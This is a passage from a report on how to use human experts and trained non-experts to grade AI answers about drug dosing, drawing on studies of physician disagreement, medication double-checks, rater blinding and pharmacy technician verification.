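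The physicians disagreed most about answers of middling quality. They disagreed on 1.9% of cases where nearly all verdicts were favourable and on 38.5% where fewer than half were. This is partly circular because the researchers measured quality by the same votes, and graders have by definition disagreed about an answer that only half of them pass. When the researchers left the vote in question out of the quality measure, the pattern remained but explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

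Physicians with almost the same standards can still give opposite verdicts on a borderline answer, because it may meet one physician's standard and narrowly miss the other's. No competent physician will accept 800 mg of enoxaparin for the 82-year-old woman. But if an answer gives the usual twice-daily schedule and ends with "your doctor may adjust this if you have kidney problems", one physician may consider that an adequate warning and another may call it a dangerous afterthought.

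Physicians disagreed about twice as often when information was missing or unclear. A separate group of physicians had already labelled many of the conversations as having no uncertainty, uncertainty that more information could resolve (such as missing context or an ambiguous phrase), or only uncertainty that medicine has not settled. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases with resolvable uncertainty, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases with only unsettled medical uncertainty. Relative to cases with no uncertainty, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high for resolvable uncertainty and about the same for unsettled medical uncertainty (an odds ratio of 1.01).

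Hard medical questions don't divide physicians more, possibly because physicians all recognise the question as open and expect the answer to reflect that. But when a fact about the patient is missing, graders may make different assumptions. For the woman whose creatinine isn't given, one physician may assume normal kidneys and approve the usual dose, while another considers her age and rejects it. Of the seven groups of criteria in HealthBench, those about whether an answer sought missing context had the most disagreement, at 30%. Graders can also differ in how much caution they want in such cases. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians judged whether 50 answers showed appropriate uncertainty, and one was noticeably stricter.

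Borgohain and Mariathas suggest adding missing information to the test questions. In a dosing question, adding the creatinine level would help the graders agree, but it would also remove the test of whether the model asks for it. A better solution is to leave the question incomplete and write the expected behaviour into the criterion, for instance "asks about kidney function before giving a treatment dose". Even then, most of the disagreement could remain, because the labels for missing information explained only 3.4% of it.

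### How far individual experts can differ

The HealthBench physicians were similarly strict when they applied narrow written criteria, but physicians can differ widely when they form an overall judgement. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* (Forster, Taljaard and colleagues, 2012), 30 physicians, most of them American, read the same 319 reports of patients who developed problems after leaving hospital and judged whether medical care had caused each problem. One physician blamed the care in 7% of cases and another in 68%. The median kappa between pairs was 0.26, and there was no case in which all 30 blamed the care.

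The researchers had no reference standard, so they used latent class analysis to estimate each physician's error rates from the pattern of agreement. This method assumes that every case has a true but hidden status and looks for the combination of true statuses and individual error rates that best fits the ratings. The estimated detection rates ranged from 6% to 93% and the false alarm rates from 2% to 50%. Neither years since graduation nor experience of reviewing records predicted how a physician rated the cases. The method can't reveal mistakes that all 30 physicians made, such as overlooking the same error.

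These estimates also show that the number of flags is a poor measure of a reviewer's accuracy. One physician flagged 39% of cases, including an estimated 77% of the true cases and 6% of the others. Another flagged 68%, including an estimated 91% of the true cases and 49% of the others. The Hannover specialist, who flagged more answers than either resident, may have raised few false alarms, like the first physician, or many, like the second.

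Requiring several experts to agree makes their judgment more reliable, but they miss more errors. Forster and colleagues calculated that if three average reviewers all blame the care, the chance that they are right exceeds 95%. But an average reviewer detects only 64% of true cases, so three independent reviewers would all flag the same true case just 26% of the time. The 95% figure also depends on nearly half of all cases being true ones. If only 1 answer in 200 were wrong, three such reviewers who all flagged an answer would be right about 21% of the time.

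### Pharmacist or physician

Dosing is a large part of pharmacists' training, so they are the obvious judges of dosing answers. Studies of hospital records partly support this. *Got the time?* (2007), a trade report on a meta-analysis, says that pharmacists are better than other reviewers at finding drug-related harm in patients' charts when they have enough time. *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients* (Klopotowska, Wierenga and colleagues, 2013) says that pharmacists in that meta-analysis found almost twice as many cases as other reviewers. The meta-analysis compared different studies, though, so some of the difference may come from the hospitals and patients.

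Klopotowska and colleagues had a senior internist and a senior clinical pharmacist independently review the records of 250 older hospital patients in the Netherlands. The two reviewers then met to decide which events counted as harm from a drug or from the lack of one, and they agreed on 118. The internist alone had noticed 32 of these, the pharmacist alone 28, and both had noticed 58. Each had therefore found about three quarters of the total, and neither profession was clearly better.

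The overlap gives a rough idea of how many events both experts missed. If they missed events independently, the true total would be about 90 × 86 / 58, or 133, which leaves about 15 that neither noticed. The real number is probably higher, because events that one expert finds hard to see are often hard for the other too. A single expert of either profession, even a very senior one, is therefore a doubtful reference standard for complicated patients.

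A pharmacist's rank seems to matter less than one might hope. In *Human-Level and Beyond*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025) gave 27 pharmacists from three Chinese hospitals a two-hour, closed-book test on reviewing prescriptions. On questions with one correct option, average scores rose from 83% for ordinary pharmacists to 90% for the most senior, but the differences between ranks were not significant. On questions with several correct options, the middle rank did slightly worse than the most junior one.

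The pharmacists did poorly when they had to identify the errors in a prescription themselves. Ordinary pharmacists had an F1 score of 0.24 out of a possible 1, and the two senior ranks scored just over 0.3. The F1 score is high only when a person names most of the errors present and few that are absent. Yang and colleagues suggest that specialisation makes pharmacists less familiar with problems outside their own field. The scoring was also harsh, because choosing the wrong one of 14 error categories meant a zero for the question. A pharmacist who noticed the wrong enoxaparin schedule could have called it an "inappropriate dosing regimen" or a drug given to an "unsuitable patient population", a category that includes people with impaired kidneys. The pharmacists also had no reference books, which they would normally consult at work.

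This evidence doesn't settle whether specialists judge better within their own field. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians disagreed more or less when grading within their specialty, but they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded, so they could have missed a real effect. For the enoxaparin question, it makes sense to ask a pharmacist or clinical pharmacologist about the dose, and a physician who treats clots whether this patient should have the drug at all. A developer who can hire only one expert should at least choose someone who regularly adjusts doses for patients with failing kidneys.

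### Time to look

Experts in these studies knew they were looking for errors. In everyday care they have other work to do, and they appear to catch far fewer. *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system* examines prescribing errors in children's care. While the hospital still used paper charts, only 9.3% of the clinical errors that the researchers identified showed any sign that staff had noticed them, though staff may have noticed others without recording it.

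In the survey *Health Information Technology Use and Patient Safety*, a third of pharmacists in Nebraska said they had been involved in an error in the previous six months. They attributed most problems to workloads that made them rush their checks. These are self-reports, and people may prefer to blame their workload rather than a gap in their knowledge.

*The impact of pharmacist oriented mode on risk control* suggests that how many errors experts find can depend heavily on how their work is organised. At a Chinese centre that prepares intravenous drugs, pharmacists rechecked prescriptions that software had already approved. They flagged 0.24% of about 40,000 prescriptions as improper under the usual arrangement, and 1.00% of a similar number under a new, pharmacist-led one. Flags for wrong doses rose from 15 to 46. If the two batches were alike and the additional flags were correct, the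 usual check missed at least three quarters of the improper prescriptions.

Even careful reviewers miss things the first time. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, a hospital committee found more events when it examined the same records again. Krichevsky and colleagues say that the Hannover centre's experts typically needed 30 to 120 minutes to answer one drug question. An evaluator given two minutes to judge such an answer can hardly repeat that research, and will have to rely on memory and on whether the answer sounds right.

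### What discussion can settle

When experts disagree, the usual remedy is adjudication, in which they discuss the case and agree on a verdict. This reliably raises agreement. In *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization*, kappas between pairs of reviewers rose from 0.14–0.33 to 0.62–0.76 after they rated the cases again. In *Group discussions improve reliability and validity of rated categories*, agreement among people classifying research papers rose from 45% to 88%. As one would want, discussion there corrected misreadings but left real differences of opinion in place.

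A dispute over the 82-year-old woman could go the same way. The pharmacist flags the twice-daily schedule, the physician passes it, and the pharmacist then points to the label's table for severe renal impairment. The physician, who had not thought of it, changes the verdict. In a majority vote, by contrast, two experts who had forgotten the rule would outvote the one who remembered it. Discussion may not resolve a dispute over which kidney formula to use. If it doesn't, the adjudicators should record that the answer is contested.

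Higher agreement doesn't guarantee that the final verdict is right. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* reports on reviewers who examined 2,064 consultations in English general practices. Working independently, they agreed on 79% of the records (kappa 0.63). But at least one reviewer flagged a missed opportunity in 207 consultations, and both did so in only 35 of these (17%). After joint review, the number flagged by at least one reviewer fell by about half, to 105, and both flagged 89 of these (85%). The agreement figures don't show whether the reviewers corrected false alarms or one persuaded the other to drop a real error.

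A consensus can also be specific to the people who reached it. Klopotowska and colleagues had a second physician and pharmacist, equally senior and trained in the same method, review 25 patients from their study. The two teams often disagreed on whether drug-related harm had occurred (kappa 0.24). When the original team reviewed a sample of its own cases a year later, it agreed with its earlier verdicts much more often (kappa 0.74). Each team had apparently developed its own consistent standard. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) describes a similar problem with AI diagnoses, where a second human panel matched the original experts' scores less closely than a group of AI judges did.

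The Dutch teams did agree on how severe the harm was, with a kappa of 0.85. They graded severity using a published scale that describes each grade for many kinds of event, but relied more on judgement to decide whether an error had caused the harm. A developer grading dosing answers could therefore gain more from settling a few rules beforehand, such as which kidney formula applies and whether a missing question counts as an error, than from holding longer meetings afterwards.

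Experts should also record their own verdicts before any discussion, and the developer should keep them. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a unanimous panel agreed from the start or gave way to one confident member. Under *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, a reporting standard, researchers should state whether reviewers worked independently and how they reached consensus. Keeping the independent verdicts also preserves minority objections, which matter because the only expert who objected to a dose may have been the only one who checked the patient's kidney function.

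## When a second checker helps

Experts who record their verdicts before discussing them are doing what hospitals call an independent double check, in which a second person reaches a result without knowing the first person's. In a primed check, the second person already knows the first result. Nurses have double-checked drugs in both ways for decades, and researchers have tried to measure how many errors the second nurse catches. Their findings can help a developer decide whether to pay two people to judge the same AI answer.

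### What a second check can add

An error gets through two checkers only if both miss it. If each checker misses a share m of the errors, and their misses are independent, together they miss m² of the errors. For example, if each misses 5%, together they miss 0.25%, or one error in 400.

In practice some errors are hard for everyone to see, so the misses are usually related. To allow for this, score each checker 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The average score is m, and its variance, a measure of spread, is m(1 − m). The share of errors that both miss is the average of the two scores multiplied together. By the definition of correlation, this equals the product of the two averages plus the correlation r times the variance:

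share both miss = m² + r × m(1 − m)

When r is 0, this is m² again. When r is 1, it is m, and the second checker adds nothing.

| Each checker misses | Both miss if r = 0 | Both miss if r = 0.5 | Both miss if r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 2.6% | 5% |
| 20% | 4% | 12% | 20% |
| 50% | 25% | 37.5% | 50% |

Correlation between two checkers' misses increases the number of errors that get past both, and the proportional increase is largest when the checkers are good. If each checker misses 5% of errors, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.5 lets through ten times as many errors, compared with 50% more if each misses half of them.

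Two checkers can miss many of the same errors even if they never communicate. Suppose two pharmacists review the same 1,000 wrong doses and each miss 50. If all the misses are momentary lapses, the second pharmacist will catch nearly all of the first one's 50, and only two or three errors will get through. But if neither pharmacist knows a certain rule about kidney function, and 40 of the wrong doses break it, both will miss those 40. Each pharmacist's miss rate is still 5%, but about 40 errors now get through, and the correlation between their misses (r) is about 0.8.

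The formula counts an error as caught if either checker flags it, so a developer gets the full benefit only by acting on every flag, including both checkers' false alarms. The careful judge in the earlier example caught 80% of the errors and flagged about 4% of the correct answers. Adding a second judge of the same quality, whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's, raises the detection rate to 96% and the false alarm rate to nearly 8%. Among 1,000 answers with five errors, the second judge would on average catch less than one more error and raise about 38 more false alarms. If the correlation between the judges' misses were 0.5, the second judge would catch only 0.4 more errors on average.

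### Errors that deceive both checkers

The size of r depends largely on where the errors come from. *Double-Checking* (David U, 2003), a column by the head of the medication safety organisation ISMP Canada, distinguishes endogenous errors from exogenous ones. An endogenous error arises in one person's mind, as when a tired pharmacist multiplies wrongly. A colleague who repeats the calculation is unlikely to make the same mistake. An exogenous error comes from the task or the surroundings, such as a screen that displays decimal points poorly. A second checker may well misread the same screen, even without knowing the first person's answer.

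A second check can fail at the comparison step even when the second person calculates the dose independently and correctly. In one case from the column, a pharmacist correctly calculated an infant's dose of the drug interferon as 0.068 mL but typed 0.68 mL into the computer. A second pharmacist repeated the calculation, also got 0.068, and then misread the 0.68 on the screen as 0.068. The column attributes the misreading to confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects to see.

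An AI answer can influence its raters the way a misleading label does. Suppose two raters separately read the twice-daily enoxaparin answer for the 82-year-old woman, this time with a clear explanation of the schedule. Both may check the multiplication, find it correct and stop there. They don't know each other's verdicts, but they have both read the same persuasive paragraph. In hospital terms, the model's answer is the first dose calculation, and each rater is making a primed check of it.

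A second rater will probably notice "800 mg" if the first is tired and misses it, but is much less likely to notice that an answer leaves out a kidney dosing rule neither of them was taught.

### Where the 95% figure comes from

Supporters of double-checking often say that it catches 95% of errors. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US organisation that works to prevent medication errors, repeats the claim in its position statement. ISMP's *Independent Double Checks* puts the detection rate at up to 95% and calculates that a double check can reduce an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. The 2003 column contains a similar sum. If a pharmacy makes errors in 5% of prescriptions and a checker misses 5% of those, only 0.25% of prescriptions reach patients with an error. (That happens to equal m² in the example above, but here one of the two 5% figures is the pharmacy's own error rate.)

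Both documents take the 95% detection rate from the same two sources, a late-1990s study of dispensing errors and a 2001 technical report from a psychology laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. The Cincinnati researchers put artificial errors into medication carts and sample pharmacy orders. Checking a dispensed drug against the order is largely a matter of matching the two, so the 95% rate is weak evidence that a second person would notice an order that is itself wrong for the patient.

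Other studies in ISMP's table found very different detection rates. Second-person checks detected 58% of drug errors in anaesthesia. In a simulation, nurses using a checklist caught 80% of wrong-patient errors when it prompted them to verify the patient's identity, and 15% when it didn't. A 58% detection rate would reduce a 10% error rate to 4.2%, not 0.5%.

### Second checks on hospital wards

The evidence from everyday care is weaker still. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, searched for studies that compared double with single checks or measured how often hospital staff did the required checks. They found 13 studies, but only three were of good quality, and none measured harm to patients. Five relied at least partly on staff reporting their own errors, a method that misses most errors.

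One of the good studies observed 1,058 doses at a Finnish hospital. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of an error were 56% lower when nurses double-checked (odds ratio 0.44). Another, from a British children's hospital, only measured whether staff followed the procedure. The third, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues, 2018), was a simulation. Koyama and colleagues counted it as showing no significant association, but ISMP cites it as evidence that double checks work.

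In one of the weaker trials, nurses gave insulin either with a required double check or under the usual hospital policy. The double-check group appeared to make fewer errors, but its errors were counted from anonymous self-reports, while researchers found the other group's errors by reviewing records. This favored the double-check group, yet the difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for some nurses having given many of the injections.

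Few of these studies distinguished independent checks from primed ones. The largest attempt, *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li, Raban and colleagues, 2020), came a year after the review. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on nine wards of a children's hospital. A reviewer who did not know which doses the nurses had double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records.

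Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses, but the nurses did one for only 36 (1.0%). They did a primed check for 92.5% and an incomplete check or none for the other 6.5%.

These mandatory checks made no clear difference. The odds ratio for an error was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), which is compatible with either a useful reduction in errors or a small increase. The interval is wide partly because the comparison group was only the 231 doses for which nurses skipped or didn't finish the check. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether independence helps. It also defined an error mainly as a departure from the doctor's order or from the instructions for giving the drug, so it didn't count a wrong dose that the doctor ordered and the nurse gave as written.

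The second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

### Why optional checks looked better

For the remaining 1,577 doses, nurses could choose whether to ask for a second check, and they did so for 416. Among these 1,577 doses, the odds of an error were 29% lower with a double check (odds ratio 0.71, interval 0.54 to 0.95), and the errors were potentially less serious. Most of the difference was in wrong-dose errors.

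One explanation is that nurses asked for help when they were unsure, so the second person had a particular doubt to resolve. That person would probably check more carefully than someone doing one of many compulsory checks. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask.

The nurses who asked may also have been working under better conditions. They were less likely to be doing two things at once and more likely to be giving drugs after six in the evening. The researchers adjusted for these differences but could not measure how careful each nurse was. A careful nurse might both ask for more checks and make fewer errors. Nurses may also have asked for help with the hardest doses, where they would otherwise have made more errors than usual, and this would bias the result in the other direction.

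Only seven of the 416 optional checks were independent, so independence does not explain the result. The study also does not establish that optional checks work better than compulsory ones, because the confidence intervals for the two odds ratios, 0.71 and 0.89, overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance.

The result on optional checks suggests letting raters of AI answers request a second opinion. But raters will only ask for one if they have doubts. Someone who has never heard of the kidney rule will confidently approve the twice-daily schedule, and no second person will see the answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* and report that nurses ask for fewer checks on drugs they know well. Familiarity with a drug is a poor guide to whether an answer needs checking if it comes from treating many patients with normal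 kidneys. A developer could automatically send every answer about an anticoagulant or a very old patient to a second rater, and let raters decide about the rest.

### When two people found more

In a simulation, researchers can plant errors and count how many nurses find. Douglass and colleagues had 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses treat a simulated patient. Of these, 21 pairs gave insulin, which hospital policy required them to double-check, and 22 gave midazolam, a sedative that needed only one check. Both scenarios contained a wrong dose and a wrong vial.

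| Planted error | Single check | Double check | Expected from two unrelated single checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 9% | 33% | 17% |
| Wrong vial | 54% | 100% | 79% |

The last column applies the formula with r = 0, meaning that the two checkers' misses are unrelated. One checker misses the wrong dose 91% of the time, so two would both miss it 83% of the time and catch it 17% of the time. The pairs in the trial caught more of both errors than this calculation predicts, although pairs usually catch fewer.

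Adding a second nurse's checks to the first's can't fully explain the result for the wrong dose. Two nurses who each catch 9% of errors can catch at most 18% between them, and only if they never catch the same one, but the trial found 33%. Talking to each other may have made the nurses more alert, or one nurse may have voiced a doubt that the other would have ignored alone. The drugs may also explain it, since nurses tend to be wary of insulin whatever the policy. Chance may have played a part too, because the 9% represents only two pairs out of 22. If it had been four, the expected figure for two checkers would have been the same 33% that the trial found. The confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.9 to almost 28.

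Even with a double check, only a third of the pairs found the wrong dose, although every pair found the wrong vial. Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020), in *What are we doing when we double check?*, argue that finding the two errors required different kinds of thinking. A nurse could find the wrong vial by comparing its label with the order, but to find the wrong dose, the nurse had to use clinical knowledge to judge whether the ordered amount suited the patient's weight. Pfeiffer and colleagues call this a plausibility review, which is close to this report's appropriateness check. Recognizing that an AI answer gives the wrong schedule for a patient with kidney failure also takes clinical knowledge, so the 33% detection rate for the wrong dose is more relevant here than the 100% rate for the wrong vial.

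Koyama and colleagues report that in this trial, independent checks found both errors more often than primed checks did. However, the researchers didn't assign pairs to either method.

### When researchers enforced independence

A later simulation tested independence directly, and *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes it as the first to do so. In 41 two-hour sessions, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals checked some sets of drugs alone and others in independent pairs, in random order. The sessions included 640 opportunities to detect a planted error.

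| Nurses | Errors caught alone | Errors caught by an independent pair | Expected if misses were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Under 5 years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

Independent pairs caught more errors overall, but the improvement was only about half of what it would have been if the two checkers' misses were unrelated. This corresponds to an r of about 0.5 in the formula. Among the more experienced nurses, r was below 0.2, and the improvement was close to what unrelated misses would have produced.

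The result for the less experienced nurses does not fit the formula. Even if both nurses always miss the same errors, a pair should do as well as one nurse, but these pairs did slightly worse than nurses working alone. The difference was not significant and may be chance. If it is real, working in pairs must have made the individual nurses less effective. Westbrook blames social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task, and reports that each nurse was 10% less likely to detect errors when working in a pair than when checking alone. The two nurses together still caught more errors than a single nurse did.

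Social loafing can raise the miss rate in the formula when people know that someone else will also check. Suppose that a rater who normally misses 20% of errors misses 30% when a colleague will read the same answer. Two such raters would let 9% of errors through instead of 4% if their misses were unrelated. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, they would let almost 20% through (0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21), so the developer would be paying two raters to catch about as many errors as one would catch working alone.

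### Fewer checks, or better ones

Westbrook concludes that hospitals should stop requiring double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. Westbrook also cites a US children's intensive care unit that dropped compulsory double checks for high-risk drugs. Neither errors nor deaths increased over 40 months and 4,417 patients. Nurses in the simulation said independent checks were not feasible on a busy ward. Much of the case against double-checking comes from one research group, since Westbrook was an author of the Koyama review, the ward study and the later simulation.

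ISMP agrees that hospitals use too many double checks and often do them badly, but would keep a few truly independent ones. It recommends them for the tasks and drugs most likely to cause serious harm, and advises against using them for every high-risk drug or every child. It also says a barcode scanner is more reliable than a second nurse for confirming the drug, dose and patient, but a second nurse may be the best protection against a wrongly programmed infusion pump.

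ISMP gives the example of chemotherapy doses based on a patient's body surface area. A hospital may find that the prescriber, the electronic record, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists all calculate or confirm the area, while nobody verifies that the treatment is for the correct cycle and day. Calculating the area again would add almost nothing. Two raters make the same mistake if they both check the arithmetic in an AI answer and neither checks the patient's kidney function.

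The disagreement is partly about whether independence is achievable. The ward study found no clear benefit from checks that were almost all primed, so it doesn't refute ISMP's position. The later simulation partly supports ISMP, since enforced independence helped experienced nurses. But ISMP's figure of up to 95% is much higher than the 78% that pairs achieved overall, even with researchers enforcing the procedure.

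Recent work suggests that most hospitals are far from enforcing independent double-checking. Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson (2026), in *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, examined the policies of 82 English hospital trusts. All the trusts required double checks for at least some drugs, and 63% required the checks to be independent, but only 26% explained how to do this or why it matters. Of the 48 medication safety officers also surveyed, 4% said that staff always followed the policy. One officer suspected that nurses ask "can you check this morphine?" when they should ask "what is this?"

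In *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025), Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues had 86 pairs of staff at a Swiss hospital prepare morphine for a fictitious patient. Between 55% and 63% of the pairs noticed each of the four planted errors, which included an expired drug and a recorded allergy to opioids. The typical pair did only one of the seven steps of the double check. Pairs checked the dose most often, in only 48% of sessions, and checked the route of administration in 9%.

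Most of the reasons staff skip checks involve working conditions. Zhao and colleagues list interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded drug rooms and the lack of a free colleague. Junior nurses may also hesitate to challenge senior ones. Training combined with visual reminders and a required second signature improved adherence in some studies, but a signature doesn't show that the second person did the check. In earlier observations at the British children's hospital in Koyama's review, staff double-checked most steps at least 90% of the time, but dose calculations only 30% of the time.

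Some hospitals are now considering doing fewer checks. Bradford Teaching Hospitals' *SAM-I Work Package 3 Research Protocol* (2026) describes a feasibility study of ways to end unnecessary checks.

### How to blind a second rater

Developers can keep two checks independent more easily than hospitals can, because rating software can hide one person's verdict from another and nobody has to leave a patient to find a colleague. The software should also hide the first rater's comments, name and seniority, any of which could lead the second rater to defer. If an answer was sent for a second check because somebody flagged it, the software should hide that too.

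The AI answer itself is harder to deal with, since raters must eventually read it. For calculations and counts, Pfeiffer and colleagues recommend that the second person write down a result before seeing the first person's, then compare the two. Software could apply this to dosing by showing the rater only the question at first. The rater would enter a dose and schedule and list any missing facts before seeing the model's reply. For the 82-year-old woman, a pharmacist who starts from her age, weight and creatinine has a good chance of writing "80 mg once a day". The model's twice-daily schedule would then stand out. If the question doesn't give her creatinine, the pharmacist can write "need kidney function first", which would make it easier to see that the AI answer didn't ask for it.

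Pfeiffer and colleagues think that independence matters much less for plausibility reviews than for calculations. They think a reviewer applying clinical knowledge mainly needs quiet and freedom from interruption. That may be true of a nurse reading a prescription, which is a few words long and contains no argument. An AI answer often includes several sentences explaining why its dose is right, which is more reason to have the rater decide first, though the hospital studies do not test this.

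Working out every answer from scratch takes time, and only one of the two raters needs to do it. That rater could answer the question before seeing the reply, while the other reads the reply as usual and looks for false or missing statements. These different approaches make them less likely to miss the same errors. They should also be free to look things up in different places. If the software gives both raters an extract from the enoxaparin label that includes the main dosing paragraph but omits the table for kidney impairment, it introduces a shared source of error.

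The interferon case is a reason not to have the rater make the final comparison by eye. If the rater enters the dose as a number with a unit, a simple program can compare it with the dose in the AI answer and flag any difference, such as 0.68 versus 0.068. Where a person has to make the comparison, Pfeiffer and colleagues suggest reading the digits from right to left, which makes it harder to see the expected number instead of the one on the page.

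To discourage social loafing, a developer can plant errors in the answers and score each rater separately. Raters then know that an error they miss will count against them even if a colleague catches it. If a second person isn't available, the same rater can review the answer again later. ISMP says that checking one's own work after hours or days has proved useful, although people are better at finding other people's errors.

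The developer can also use planted errors to estimate r. Suppose that two raters each miss 40 of 200 planted errors, a miss rate of 20%. If their misses were unrelated, they would both miss about eight errors. If they both miss 24, or 12%, then r is (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16, or 0.5. The developer should then read those 24 answers. If most of them involve kidney function, the developer needs a rater who knows that subject rather than a third rater with the same training.

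## Splitting the judgement between trained non-experts and experts

Raters who know about kidney function are scarce, but parts of checking a dosing answer don't require that knowledge. Anyone careful can see that "800 mg" in an answer differs from "80 mg" in an answer key. Many pharmacies already give matching checks to trained staff without a pharmacist's degree and have pharmacists judge whether a prescription is appropriate. A developer could divide the work in the same way, using trained non-experts, people who have no professional qualification in dosing but have learned one checking task and passed a test on it.

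### What a checklist can add

In the simulation in ISMP's table, a prompt to verify identity raised detection of wrong-patient errors from 15% to 80%. The simulation also tested harder kinds of error. Ten nurses from a hospital's outpatient chemotherapy unit checked infusion pumps that another nurse, played by an actor, had programmed. Each nurse checked seven pumps with the unit's existing checklist and seven with a revised one that added the identity prompt, an instruction to compare the name and record number on the patient's armband with those on the drug label.

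The revised list also had a prominent prompt to stop and consider whether the order made sense. But with either list, the nurses found none of the 30 clinical decision errors, in which the order itself was wrong for the patient.

The nurses did far better on pump settings, which both lists named one by one, and caught at least 80% of those errors. Their detection rate for mismatches between the order and the drug label was in between, at 45% with the old list and 60% with the new one. Both lists included a step for comparing the two documents but didn't specify which details to compare.

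A nurse had to compare the order with what she knew about chemotherapy to find a clinical decision error, and a reminder to think can't supply missing knowledge. The researchers offered another explanation, that people find it hard to switch from mechanical comparison to clinical reasoning, and suggested separating the two tasks. The experiment included only ten nurses from one unit, so its results can't show which explanation is right. Under either one, ending a grader's checklist with "consider whether the dose is safe" will probably help little.

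### Technicians who check other technicians

Pharmacy technicians prepare medicines under a pharmacist's supervision. Traditionally, after a technician fills a prescription, the pharmacist decides whether the drug and dose suit the patient and confirms that the container holds what the prescription says. In technician product verification, a second technician confirms the container's contents instead.

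Andreski, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing Community Pharmacy Practice*, describe a pilot in Wisconsin. At first, pharmacists verified products as usual, and a second person rechecked 12,891 of them and found errors in 0.16%. Specially trained technicians then took over the verification. Pharmacists rechecked 27,447 of the items the technicians had approved and found errors in 0.01%, or about three items.

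Before working alone in the pilot, a technician had to verify 1,000 prescriptions with at least 99.8% accuracy while a pharmacist audited every one. Afterwards, a pharmacist rechecked at least 5% of each technician's items every day. Technicians could not verify mailed or delivered prescriptions, drugs that needed mixing, or any item for which someone had overridden the pharmacy's software. Pharmacists still counselled the patients and assessed whether every prescription was appropriate.

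The result does not establish that technicians check better than pharmacists. The pharmacies reported their own errors, and they had joined partly because of their good records. The technicians worked in a later period, so any other improvement in the pharmacies would have made the technicians look better. The excluded prescriptions may also have been harder to verify. The funders were the Pharmacy Society of Wisconsin, which employed two of the authors, and the National Association of Chain Drug Stores, a trade group whose members stand to gain from delegation. In an earlier Iowa pilot that Andreski and colleagues describe, the error rate was 0.27% with pharmacists and 0.51% with technicians, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

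In *Chemotherapy order second check and error discovery rates by pharmacists and technicians*, Gundrum, Brown and Collingridge (2021) avoided the before-and-after problem by having a pharmacist and a chemotherapy-trained technician check the same orders. The two agreed 96.8% of the time (kappa 0.88), and the technicians correctly identified more errors than the pharmacists. The technicians checked dose calculations and infusion rates as well as labels, so trained non-experts can handle arithmetic when they know which calculation to do.

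### Why high accuracy proves little

Nobody in the Wisconsin pilot counted the errors that existed before the technicians' check, so the checkers' detection rate is unknown. If the technicians who filled the prescriptions got 1% of them wrong, the checkers had about 274 errors to find among the audited items and missed three, a detection rate of 99%. If only 0.02% were wrong, the checkers had five or six to find and missed about half.

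In the first phase, pharmacists let errors through in 0.16% of items, so the people filling prescriptions must have made errors in at least that share. If they kept making errors at the same rate, and the later audits were equally thorough, the technicians caught at least nine in ten errors. But a before-and-after comparison can't confirm either assumption.

The qualifying test has the same weakness. Its 99.8% accuracy requirement allows a candidate to miss two errors in 1,000 items. If the people filling prescriptions make one error in 500, a candidate who approves everything without looking will pass about two times in three.

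Random audits are also slow to expose a careless checker. Suppose a technician verifies 100 items a day and lets through one error per 1,000 items. A 5% audit covers five items a day, so it will find one of those errors about every 200 working days.

Pharmacists' matching checks looked less impressive when researchers counted errors beforehand. At one teaching hospital, observers examined 140,755 doses that technicians had filled and found errors in 3.6%. The pharmacists' routine check caught only 79% of those errors, although more than 99% of doses were correct afterwards.

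Planting errors solves most of these problems. *Pharmacy Technician Unit Dose Certification Program* (Paluck, Thompson and Dumontet, 1995) describes a Canadian hospital where technicians qualified by checking drug trays for six wards, with three or four errors planted in each ward's trays. The hospital allowed two mistakes per 1,200 packages. If the whole test was about that size, candidates had to find roughly nine in ten of the 18 to 24 planted errors, and anyone who approved everything would have failed. All seven technicians passed. In later routine work, half of the recorded errors that technicians had missed were wrong strengths, which suggests that a test for graders of AI dosing answers should include many errors of that kind.

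Even a perfect score on 20 planted errors leaves considerable doubt about a checker's miss rate. A checker who misses 14% of errors would still catch all 20 about 5% of the time. To rule out a miss rate above 5% with the same confidence, a developer would need the checker to catch all of about 60 planted errors.

Few studies have measured how well technicians detect errors. Wilson's *Review of Tech-Check-Tech* (2002) found ten studies comparing technicians with pharmacists, but only two gave detection rates, which averaged 97% for technicians and 94% for pharmacists. Those rates come from matching checks, and detection was much lower when the planted errors were in the prescriptions themselves. In *Detection and correct handling of prescribing errors in Dutch hospital pharmacies* (2013), Beex-Oosterhuis, de Vogel and colleagues sent 57 pharmacies prescriptions for fictitious patients, with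 wrong doses, unsuitable drugs and harmful combinations. The pharmacists and technicians together found 59% of the errors. Pharmacies whose technicians followed written protocols had somewhat better odds of handling an error correctly (odds ratio 1.30), so written rules may also help with part of an appropriateness check.

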